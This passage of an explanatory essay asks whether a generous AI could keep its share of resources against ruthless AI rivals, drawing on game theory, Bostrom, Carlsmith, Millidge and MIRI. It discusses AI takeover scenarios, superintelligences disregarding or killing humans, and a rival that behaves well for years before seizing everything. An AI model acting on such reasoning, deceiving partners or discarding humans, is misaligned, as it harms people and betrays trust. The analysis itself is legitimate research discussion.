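*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reaches a similar conclusion about human fortunes. At present, extra capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it, so heavy saving pushes interest rates down and wages up. Once robots and AI can do all the work, this correction disappears because capital can keep multiplying without workers, and whoever saves the largest share of their income pulls further and further ahead. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income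 to go to charitable foundations and trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if interest rates were many times higher. If a family spent its fortune in one burst, its heirs could probably never catch up.

To win this contest, an AI that saves patiently must also take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to go to people who start out rich, save patiently, keep to their plan and take the right amount of risk. The best-known guide to how much risk to take is the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that means staking 20% of one's wealth each time. Someone who stakes less grows more slowly, and someone who repeatedly stakes much more will almost certainly go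 broke in the end. An altruistic AI that valued each additional happy life as much as the last would be tempted to take that risk and stake nearly everything, because doing so gives the highest average outcome, even though the average would come from a few enormous wins.

In a 2026 conversation with Patel, the economist Alex Imas doubted that people would save without end. He said most people eventually have enough and turn to status, as the titans of industry did when they built libraries. He conceded that he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few exceptions mattered. Trammell replied that such exceptions already exist, but that their fortunes did not take over the economy in the past because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. He added that an altruist might also save almost without limit if, as a utilitarian, they wanted resources to create happy beings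 later. An altruist and a miser behave alike while they are saving, and Patel thought it made little difference what such an optimiser was greedy for.

Trammell and Patel also suggest a law setting a minimum rate of spending for everyone, to stop the heaviest savers from outgrowing everybody else. Such a law would also protect early generosity. If both AI systems had to spend 5% of their output, the generous one could give its 5% to strangers while the rival bought luxuries, and neither would gain on the other.

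### What it costs to stay faithful

A plan to give later works only if whoever controls the resources later still wants to give. As Bostrom noted, error correction does not stop a mind from changing as it learns. In most versions of this scenario, the AI will also have designed several generations of successors by then.

Making sure that its successors still want to give might take a lot of the generous AI's resources. If testing them used 1% of its output throughout the contest, it would fall as far behind as if it had given that 1% away, and after 44 doublings it would hold 42% of the total without having helped anyone. If it instead used 1% of its starting resources to find a reliable way of passing on its values, the effect would be like that of a one-time gift, and it would end with 49.7%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the problem has to be solved again for each new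 design.

An AI could also skip the checks and accept some drift. Suppose it builds one generation of successors per doubling, and each time 1% of them stop caring about others. After 44 generations, the group would have kept pace, but only 64% would still be generous. More than a third of the group's resources would belong to systems that did not intend to give them away.

Rivals with definite goals have the same burden, since an AI that wants paperclips also has to make sure that its successors want them. A rival that doesn't mind what its successors value, provided they are powerful, avoids this work entirely. It can try radical new designs and spread copies widely without worrying about which of them stay loyal. There is some historical support for this. Several countries lost control of their colonies and still shaped much of the world through them, and the most powerful societies today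 are not the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly. But neither example involves a mind that could inspect its own successors, and a good method of inspection might make loyalty easy to ensure.

### A little sunlight for Earth

Some kinds of generosity might take far less than 1% of an AI's income. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with a shell of energy collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, they could leave a gap to keep Earth in sunlight. Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output reach Earth, so the gap would reduce their income by that fraction, which is about 22 million times less than a 1% gift. Some optimists conclude that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone, since the solar system is so large.

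Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected this reasoning in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares leaving the gap to a gift from the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but being rich gives him no reason to. Similarly, an AI that cared nothing for humans would be slightly better off without the gap, so it would not leave one.

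Yudkowsky doesn't expect humans to be able to buy the sunlight either. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that a trading partner's work is worth more than the land or sunlight the partner lives on. After cars arrived, a horse's work was not always worth the hay it needed to live. He also doubts that every AI would be content with a few gigawatts. If a company built one that was, it would consider that AI a failure, and the company or a competitor would build a more ambitious one.

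Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Replying in the comments, Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so very slight care would be enough to save them. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and said most societies would spend far more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Soares had already argued in the post that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it good altogether. He replied to Christiano that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but might then replace them with an imitation that suited it better.

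This dispute is about whether an AI would care at all, and a generous AI does by definition. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that did care could spare the resources to look after people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Once the generous AI has spread through the solar system, sparing Earth would not measurably reduce its share. However, it would need to control the part of the sky that Earth's sunlight passes through and let the light through, because the rival could collect any light it simply left uncollected.

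The generous AI faces a harder problem earlier, while Earth is still a large part of what the two systems have. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. AI systems as a whole would lose well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. But Greenblatt lists an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases in which an AI's slight care for people would not save them. Christiano agrees that a delay of a few days matters little to society as a whole but can greatly change one competitor's share. He considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

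How much a delay hurts the generous AI depends on how quickly resources are doubling. If it pauses for a time d while its rival keeps doubling every T, its resources fall to 2^(−d/T) of the rival's. With a doubling time of one year, a month's pause leaves it with 48.6% of their combined resources. If resources double every month, the same pause leaves it with a third, and if they double every week, with about 5%. So if growth is fast enough, a kindness that would barely set back AI systems as a group could still ruin the only one that shows it.

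### People who need help now

Giving later does not help a person who starves during the contest, but helping that person early means giving up far more resources later. In the example with 100 units each, the generous AI gives away 0.1 units in its first year. If it had reinvested them and kept pace with the rival, they would have grown to about 1.8 trillion units after 44 doublings. An AI that gave equal weight to everyone it could ever help would consider nearly every early gift wasteful.

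Human donors face a milder version of this choice. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that an imagined philanthropist, Shivani, could save her money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity arises (quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*). Waiting may suit a donor who wants to help people in the distant future, but it is a poor way to help people who are alive now.

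An AI that waits to give also has to decide when to stop waiting. In Shulman's story, physics sets the stopping point, because the race ends when there are no more galaxies to reach. AI companies competing for customers have no such stopping point. As long as resources keep doubling, last year's reason for waiting is also a reason to wait another year, so the AI could always intend to give and never do it.

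The generous AI could instead use a fixed amount of its output to support people from the beginning and postpone the rest of its giving. Human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, which is about 4% of the energy humanity uses today. If the AI controlled half of that energy and supplied all 800 gigawatts, it would use 8% of its starting output and end with about 48% of all resources. The real amount would be larger, because growing food takes more energy than the food contains, and people also need homes and medicine. If support took half of the AI's starting output, the AI would end with a third of all resources. Both figures assume that the amount of support stays fixed. If people expected their living standards to rise with the economy, supporting them would again take a constant percentage of the AI's output, and its share of resources would keep falling with every doubling.

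## The case that generosity can repay its cost

A patient AI keeps its share of resources by delaying its help to others. Others think an AI could help now and still keep its share, because it will get back some of what it gives. In the donation game, where a player gives up c so that another gains b, givers became less common because givers and non-givers benefited equally. If givers receive more of the benefit than non-givers do, they can maintain their numbers or even spread.

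### Five ways for help to come back

Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) describes five mechanisms that direct benefits towards cooperators. Each works only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds a threshold.

| Mechanism | b/c must exceed | What the symbols mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/r | r is relatedness, the probability that helper and recipient share a gene | 2 for full siblings, 8 for cousins |
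| Direct reciprocity | 1/w | w is the probability that the same two players meet again | 2 if w is 50% |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/q | q is the probability of knowing another player's reputation | 5 if q is 20% |
| Network reciprocity | k | k is the average number of neighbours each player has | 4 on a square grid |
| Group selection | 1 + n/m | n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups | 1.5 for 20 groups of up to 10 |

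The kin rule is Hamilton's rule rearranged. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated it when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, which is exactly the break-even point. Two copies of the same AI model have a relatedness close to 1, so almost any help between them would satisfy the rule if it benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper.

Direct reciprocity works through repeated meetings. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. Let b be 3, c be 1 and w be 90%, so that a pair meets ten times on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 per round, or 20 in all. A permanent defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. In general, cooperators resist defectors if:

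(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

This simplifies to b/c > 1/w. But the rule only covers whether cooperators who already make up the whole population can keep defectors from spreading. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and never earns it back. With these numbers, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only when they make up more than 1/18 of the population, or about 6%.

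In indirect reciprocity, two players may never meet twice, but others hear how they behaved. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Let b be the benefit of receiving help, c what the helper gives up, and q the fraction of players who know a defector's record. In a population of cooperators, each gains b − c per round. A lone defector gets help only from those who don't know its record, so it gains b(1 − q). If b is 3, c is 1 and half of the players know its record, the defector gains 1.5 and each cooperator gains 2. If only 20% know, the defector gains 2.4, more than a cooperator does.

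In a network, players interact only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and mostly help one another. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, a benefit of 3 for a cost of 1 per neighbour helped isn't enough for cooperation to spread. The required ratio of benefit to cost rises with the number of neighbours because a player with many neighbours is harder to surround with cooperators.

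In group selection, defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each split eliminates another group. Cooperation is favoured more easily when there are many small groups. With 20 groups of up to 10 members, the benefit to the recipient must be more than 1.5 times what the cooperator gives up, but with 10 groups of up to 50 it must be more than 6 times. These thresholds come from a rule Nowak derived for weak selection and rare splits.

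Punishment can increase cooperation, but Nowak leaves it off the list, noting that every evolutionary model of punishment up to then relied on a mechanism that is on the list, such as reputation.

### Why forgiveness can beat strict retaliation

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two AI agents that both play it are exchanging real data, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agent A sends junk by accident. In the next round, agent B copies A and sends junk, while A copies B's last move and sends real data. They then swap roles each round, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake may return both to sending real data, or it may leave both sending junk and getting 1 each. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes and each agent averages 2.25, however rare the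 mistakes are.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that arbitrarily small amounts of noise cause this damage, and that some unconditional generosity repairs it without inviting exploitation. The standard version, generous tit-for-tat, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also cooperates after a defection with some probability f.

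If f is too high, cheating pays. A partner who cheats once gains 5 − 3 = 2. If it then returns to cooperating, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − f, and retaliation costs it 3, because it gets 0 when it would have had 3. In a game with no foreseeable end, cheating once brings no gain as long as:

2 ≤ 3(1 − f)

So f can be at most one third. A partner who cheats in every round gets 5 when the other player overlooks the cheating and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4f. This is below 3 as long as f is less than one half, so occasional cheating sets the tighter limit.

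In the donation game, a single defection saves c and leads to an expected loss of b(1 − f), which puts the limit on forgiveness at f = 1 − c/b. The limit is the same for a permanent defector. If b is 3 and c is 1, a player can overlook two defections in three. The larger b is relative to c, the more forgiving a player can be.

If each agent makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, while two players who forgive a third of defections cooperate 97% of the time.

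Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, doesn't use a forgiveness rate. A player repeats its last move if it went well and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection, the player who gained from it defects again and the one who lost switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. According to Nowak, tit-for-tat is better at starting cooperation where almost everybody defects, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it. But win-stay, lose-shift is a poor defence against a permanent defector, because the player does badly every round, so it keeps changing its move and cooperates every other round.

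Forgiveness doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied a game with noise in which players take turns. It found a stable alliance of cooperative strategies, led by one named Forgiver, but also two stable populations in which nobody cooperates. Forgiveness can also be harder to sustain when one relationship affects another, as when someone cheated by one partner retaliates against the next. This spillover is called *crosstalk*. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) calculates that cooperators must be less generous to hold off a lone defector when there is more crosstalk or when each player has more neighbours. An AI service that deals with thousands of others at once might therefore have little room for leniency.

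No one has found a strategy that wins everywhere. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments, and no single strategy did well in all of them.

### Extortion, and what replaces it

An unscrupulous rival can do more than simply defect. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. It does this by choosing how likely it is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A player can use this method for extortion, ensuring that its gain above the mutual-defection payoff is always some multiple of its partner's.

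For a multiple of 3, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy is:

- after both cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13;
- after only the extortioner cooperated, cooperate with probability 1/2;
- after only the partner cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26;
- after both defected, never cooperate.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both end up with 1. Full cooperation therefore gains the extortioner 2.73 and the partner 0.91. A partner that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score will learn to cooperate fully, which gives the extortioner the larger gain. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the partner. It could refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, lowering both scores, but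 that achieves nothing if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

Extortion earns less as it spreads through a population, because extortioners who meet each other get no more than the mutual-defection payoff. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, a mirror image of extortion. A player using one of these strategies cooperates fully with anyone who does the same. If the other player defects, both fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff, but the opponent's shortfall is only a fraction χ of the generous player's, where χ lies between 0 and 1.

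The table uses the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A generous player with χ = 2/3 plays an extortioner that demands three times its partner's gain.

| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| A generous player earns | 2 | 0.29 |
| An extortioner earns | 0.86 | 0 |

An extortioner easily beats a generous player in a match between the two. But a lone extortioner among 99 generous players averages 0.86, while they average 1.98 because they mostly play each other. Even a lone generous player among 99 extortioners scores higher than they do, averaging 0.29 while they average less than 0.01. In a population of two, the extortioner scores higher because there is only one match and it wins. With these numbers, a lone generous player outscores the extortioners around it in any population of five or more.

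Stewart and Plotkin proved a general version. They call a strategy robust if selection never favours a newcomer replacing it. In a population of N players, when selection is weak, a generous strategy of their kind is robust if:

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

The minimum is about 0.51 for 100 players, 0.8 for three, and 1 for two. At 1, a player no longer accepts a larger loss than its opponent, so it isn't generous. The formula also limits generosity in large populations, where a player can accept at most about twice its opponent's shortfall.

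They then simulated populations of 100 players who started as extortioners and copied whoever did well. These populations became more generous. In simulations that allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players were nearly absent.

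Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion no longer prevailed once a population had more than about ten members. In a small population, a player can gain by reducing others' payoffs, since success depends on doing better than a few rivals. The result is discouraging if a handful of companies run most AI systems and each makes all of its copies behave alike, because millions of agents might then amount to only a few competitors.

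Hilbe and colleagues also found that extortion can last in large populations when members of one population play only against members of another, because extortioners then don't have to play against each other. When one population adapted more slowly than the other, its members learned to extort and took more than 90% of the gains on average. The faster population kept adjusting to its opponents' behavior, so they could easily train it. A generous AI that revises its conduct after every setback could be exploited in the same way by a rival that never yields.

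Players can also get around the weakness by recognising their own kind. According to *The Art of War*, extortion can be effective if players identify their opponents and adapt to them, for example by cooperating with copies of themselves and extorting everyone else. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in the Moran process, a model of a finite population in which successful members leave copies that replace others one at a time. The strategies best at resisting invaders used "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which a player recognises its own kind. AI models could probably recognise their own kind much more easily than animals can, but the resulting cooperation would not extend beyond the group.

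These results all depend on simple players following fixed rules. AI models can write their own strategies, and in simulations by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), cooperative strategies usually won, though random errors helped aggressive ones.

### Giving that earns trust because it is expensive

An AI may also give to show that it is a good partner. Anyone can promise to be honest, so a promise alone is weak evidence. A large gift can be stronger evidence, provided that an honest AI gains enough from being trusted to make up for the gift and a cheat does not. Economists and biologists call this costly signalling.

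In the repeated donation game, for example, an honest AI that expects ten rounds of cooperation stands to gain 20 units, while a cheat gains 3 in the first round before the other player stops dealing with it. Suppose agents will deal only with those who have publicly given away 5 units. The honest AI would still come out 15 units ahead, but the cheat would lose 2, so it stays away. Any required gift between 3 and 20 units would deter the cheat but not the honest AI.

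A gift proves that a partner is honest only if it is larger than what a cheat could steal. If a cheat could steal 50 units before anybody noticed, an honest partner would have to give away more than 50 to prove itself, but it expects to earn only 20 from the relationship. So the method works for ordinary business and fails when a single betrayal is worth more than the whole relationship. A rival that planned to behave well for years and then seize everything would still profit after giving the gift.

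The same logic applies to apologies. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* models agents that can forgive a broken agreement without losing out if the apology is sincere. The models represent sincerity by making the apologiser give up a substantial payoff. Otherwise, an agent could keep defecting and apologising.

Such a signal doesn't have to help anyone. Burning 5 units in public would prove as much as giving them to hungry people. Recipients benefit only if onlookers or the giver would rather see the units given away than burned. The size of the gift also depends on how tempting it is to cheat, not on how much people need. Bostrom's doubt applies here too, since an auditor who could inspect an AI directly would make the signal unnecessary. How far rival systems could inspect each other is a separate question.

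### Competition as the source of kindness

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more broadly that competition gave people values such as kindness. Millidge was replying to "Meditations on Moloch", which treats these values as things that competitors sacrifice to win.

Millidge's first example is plankton, which live in one of the most competitive environments on Earth. The ocean contains a huge variety of them, although the argument from Moloch would seem to predict that a single perfect species had replaced all the rest. Organisms have limited energy, so they cannot be best at everything. Each species also creates openings for others, and when one becomes very successful, the rest can gain by specialising against it. Millidge compares this last effect to a coalition forming against someone who is about to take over.

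People evolved under similar pressure, and cooperating groups can beat individuals who fight alone. Millidge thinks affection and friendship evolved because they support mutual help, and anger and envy because they make people punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as honour, duty and charity. He gives the later example of liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

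Millidge thinks that values mostly drift at random when competition eases. This contradicts the essay, which counts spare resources as a protection for good values.

The plankton show that competition can preserve variety, but they aren't evidence about generosity. Humans are better evidence, because selection shaped them and they are kind to one another. However, Millidge lists six conditions under which that kindness evolved, and he isn't sure that AI systems will meet all of them.

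- **Roughly equal power.** Coalitions can discipline a bully only if they are stronger than it is. Gaps in ability between AI systems might become too large for this. Millidge adds that an AI could be stronger than any single rival and still weaker than all of them together, which would leave room for coalitions.
- **Gains from trade.** People want many things, so they can nearly always find something to exchange. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have much less to trade with one that wanted only staplers.
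- **Policing of defectors.** Many human values exist to prevent cheating. If AI systems could read each other's thoughts, they might make cheating impossible, and those values would no longer have a purpose. Millidge thinks this might be a good thing.
- **Memory and reputation.** Agents have to meet repeatedly and remember who did what. He expects AI systems to do better than people here, because they could track one another's conduct indefinitely.
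- **Communication.** AI systems might exchange internal states directly instead of talking. They might even merge, and then theories about separate agents striking bargains would no longer describe them.
- **Limited computation.** Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out in every case whether theft would pay. An AI with enough computing power could do that calculation each time, and cooperate only until defection became the better option.

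The last condition matters most for whether an AI would remain generous. A reader of the talk objected that people easily drop habits that stop being useful, as children stop asking for lifts once they grow up. On this view, an AI that cooperates because it works, whether from habit or calculation, would betray its allies as soon as cooperation stopped working. Only an AI that valued friendship for its own sake would stay loyal. Humans evolved such feelings partly because they could not evolve perfect foresight, and AI developers may not face the same constraint.

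Another reader asked how humans have treated other animals. Friendship evolved among beings of similar power, and it did not stop people from building factory farms. Someone defending the talk conceded in reply that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

### What is left for people with nothing to offer

Most of the mechanisms above don't reward unconditional giving. For the reasons Hendrycks gave, kin selection, direct reciprocity and group selection do little for people with nothing to offer. Network clusters do no better, because they lose whatever a member gives to outsiders. Generous tit-for-tat is also conditional. It forgives occasionally because its partner can still cooperate in future, and a player who always forgave would be easy to exploit.

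Indirect reciprocity is the exception, because someone other than the recipient rewards the helper. As Nowak points out, people donate to charities that do not donate to them, and they may gain a good reputation by doing so. The necessary reward can be small. If an AI gave away 1% of its output and its reputation raised that output by about 1%, it would have as much to reinvest as its rival. An AI that gave away 10% would need about 11% more output, and one that gave away half would need to double its output.

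But onlookers have to treat the giver better than they treat others, and it isn't obvious why they would. They lose nothing by admiring a gift, but they lose money or quality by sending business to a more expensive or less capable system. An onlooker who leaves this to others still benefits from generous AI systems, so rewarding generosity is itself a social dilemma.

A norm about whom to help can solve this problem. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that selection in their model led to a simple norm of this kind. Players gain a good reputation if they help good players or refuse to help bad ones, and a bad reputation if they do the opposite. Players then have a reason to shun bad players, since helping them would damage their own reputations.

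Suppose AI systems shunned any system that refused to give 1 unit per round to people in need. If dealing with the others is worth 2 units per round, a system that gives keeps 1 and a system that refuses gets nothing, so even a selfish system would give. Chassang's farmers who trade only with those who share beer with humans apply this kind of pressure.

The same pressure could enforce almost any shared demand. AI systems could just as well shun those that failed to burn 1 unit per round, or those that spent resources on humans. Under stern-judging, how helping affects an AI's reputation depends on whether the recipient counts as good. In the usual models, players earn good standing through how they act when it is their turn to help, but people with nothing to give never get a turn. A norm that counted them as good would protect them, but if the norm counted them as bad, the generous AI would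 damage its reputation by feeding them.

Givers who already care about the same people are in a better position. *Extraordinary siblings* (2025) models two relatives, Ivan and Alyosha, who each make their help to a third, Dmitri, depend on the other's contributions. Dmitri gives nothing back. If Ivan promises to match Alyosha's help and then breaks his word, Alyosha can withhold help in the next round, and for some costs and benefits this keeps the arrangement stable. Generous AI systems could likewise match one another's gifts to humans. If they all gave 1%, none would fall behind the others. But Ivan and Alyosha both have a stake in Dmitri's welfare because he is family. An unscrupulous AI has no such stake in the welfare of humans, so the threat to stop helping them wouldn't persuade it to give.

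Generosity to the powerless might also be unusually good evidence of an AI's character. An AI that treats a useful partner well may only be looking after its own interests, but kindness to people who can do nothing for it suggests that it will also be decent to a partner that later becomes weak. AI systems that expected newer models to overtake them would have reason to care about that, and they might prefer allies with a record of kindness to humans. The evidence weakens once everyone knows that such kindness attracts allies, because an unscrupulous rival can then be kind for the same reason. The people it helps are no worse off for its motive while the reward lasts.

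Giving improves a system's reputation only when others see it. A system that feeds a thousand people in front of an audience gains more than one that quietly feeds ten thousand, and helping unpopular people does little for a reputation. If onlookers can't tell a 1% gift from a 0.1% gift with better publicity, systems that give the smaller one will gain ground. Onlookers also need something to offer in return. At present, many of them are human customers, who can choose an AI partly for how it treats other people. If humans lost that buying power, the generous AI would depend on how other AI systems judged its gifts. Millidge suggests connecting human brains more directly to AI systems so that people can take part in their economy, which would give people something to offer again.

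## The case that generosity survives only if competition is limited

A generous AI that plans to give later can still lose if its rival's best strategy is one it cannot copy. A good reputation won't help if nobody with anything to offer cares how it treats people. Writers who take both problems seriously tend to conclude that generosity is safe only if something limits competition, such as a law, a dominant power, or the difficulty of taking what somebody else holds.

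### Why Bostrom wanted a single order

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as something that can both prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land.

Such powers could protect the generous AI through a simple tax. Suppose a law taxes AI systems 1% of their output but lets them subtract their gifts to people in need from the tax they owe. Each of the two systems in the original example produces 10 units in the first year. The generous AI gives away 0.1 and owes nothing, while its rival pays 0.1 in tax. Both reinvest 9.9, so the generous AI keeps half of all resources however long they compete.

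Now suppose a neighbouring country of the same size has no such tax. The first country's economy grows 1% more slowly, and after the neighbour's has doubled 44 times, the first makes up 42% of their combined economy. The law has stopped selection between the two AI systems, but not between the two countries. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would work.

He thought taxing ruthless systems would usually be better than banning them, because many would be useful, as other species are useful to people. A robot that owned property and felt nothing might reduce the generous AI's share of the economy but make the economy so much larger that the AI had more to give.

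Bostrom suggests that a singleton could be something other than a government, such as a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. It could also be a moral code whose followers favour one another, once it has so many followers that everyone else would benefit from joining. If AI systems everywhere shunned those that refused to give, and could enforce this reliably, their norm would come close to being a singleton.

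Distance makes enforcement harder, because a singleton that spread through space would have to govern colonies that its messages took thousands of years to reach. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. The singleton could also put off colonisation until it knew how to do this.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody set up a singleton and a war for resources broke out. Generous and ruthless agents would probably fight on both sides. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of the generous ones would end up on the winning side, and their allies could never betray them. But the winning alliance would be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

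### Races that everyone wants to stop

In his talk, Carlsmith sets aside two simpler worries before turning to the one that troubles him most. The first is that human workers will be unable to compete with advanced AI. He is sure of this, but human values could still do well if capable AI systems worked on their behalf, just as parents who aren't strong can hire a guard to protect their children. The second is that it may be difficult to give an AI good values. Carlsmith asks what happens after developers have succeeded.

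Carlsmith then separates two problems that he thinks "Meditations on Moloch" treats as one. The first is races that leave everyone worse off. Suppose two AI systems with 100 units of resources each spend 30 on weapons only because the other does. Each has 70 left and is no safer. Both would gain from a treaty that let them keep all 100, if each could trust the other to comply. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology should make commitments easier.

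Other rivals would have no interest in a treaty. A locust that values weapons for their own sake loses something it wants when it disarms. In Carlsmith's main example, a civilisation can burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people would hate to do this, and so would one that wants to fill it with paperclips, so those two could agree not to, but a locust would burn the galaxy and move on.

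In Shulman's race, the Eudaimonians ended up only a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Over the same 10 billion light years, a 1% difference in speed would put them 100 million light years behind, and the Locusts would reach every galaxy in between first. If the Eudaimonians burned their galaxies too, they would keep up but have nothing left to give. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether burning a galaxy would really add that much speed.

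In the talk he says that nobody can coordinate with locusts. He is less absolute in ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, where he says that those who want to use the resources have the weaker bargaining position. The generous AI might offer a locust some galaxies to burn if it leaves the others alone. But the locust could hold out for a great many, since it loses much less than the generous AI does if the talks fail.

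### Other disadvantages of good values

Carlsmith lists several more ways in which an AI's values could hold it back, even against rivals that are not locusts.

- Moral constraints rule out some profitable moves. An honest AI selling computing time admits that it has no other buyer, while its rival invents one and gets a higher price.
- The best strategy may itself do harm. If the most productive factories used workers who suffered, an AI that wanted to prevent suffering could match its rival's output only by causing some.
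- Humans are fragile. An AI that has to shield a city full of people cannot abandon the city and regroup elsewhere, as a rival with backup copies could.
- Some systems don't care whether their values drift. They save whatever the generous AI spends on checking its successors.
- Some values are easier to spread. A promise of riches may win allies faster than an appeal to feed strangers.
- Less reflection can mean more speed. One AI spends a year asking whether its probes might destroy life on other planets. Its rival launches at once, although it would have been horrified if it had thought about the question.

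The first two come from scruples rather than from giving, but the need to protect humans follows directly from caring about people who cannot look after themselves.

An audience member pointed out that bad agents could have such handicaps too. A cruel system might have strict taboos of its own, or fragile things it wanted to protect. Carlsmith agreed that his test was severe, since he could search all possible values for ones that would beat the good ones. A generous AI has to cope only with the rivals that actually appear. He also doesn't think competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

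Even so, he expects some pressure towards locusts, because an AI that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that wants growth only as a means to something else.

The usual remedy is to prevent anyone from creating such systems, or to restrain them before they become too powerful to stop. This could mean limits on space settlement, reproduction, weapons or new technology. Carlsmith finds the idea frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also told ForeCast that he regretted the word "locust" because it suggests a pest, when real agents would value power and growth to different degrees. He would like any grand bargain to include as many of them as possible.

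### Could a generous AI hold what it has?

Competition would also threaten a generous AI much less if nobody could profit by seizing others' resources. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls a situation defence-dominant when holding territory takes much less effort and far fewer resources than conquering it. A weak power can then survive next to a strong one. The generous AI would need no singleton to protect it, and it could give away as much as it liked without fear of invasion.

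Millidge has analysed a hypothetical war between two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart, fought with the best technology that known physics allows. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, three kinds of attack look possible, and a well-prepared defender can counter each.

- Lasers from across a galaxy could combine into a beam of 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker's information about its target would be 5 million years old by then. It could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but it would almost always miss habitats that changed course at random.
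- Missiles could steer towards moving targets. Even at 90% of the speed of light, however, they could give the defender some 250,000 years of warning, and a small push from a laser would send them harmlessly past.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival, and their exhaust would give them away.

Attacking a prepared defender would therefore use far more resources than the captured galaxy could provide. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by not attacking. But scattering habitats through space for defence wastes energy that a civilisation clustered around its stars would save. Strong defences would also protect bad regimes. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk noted that nobody could then win a just war against a civilisation that made its inhabitants suffer.

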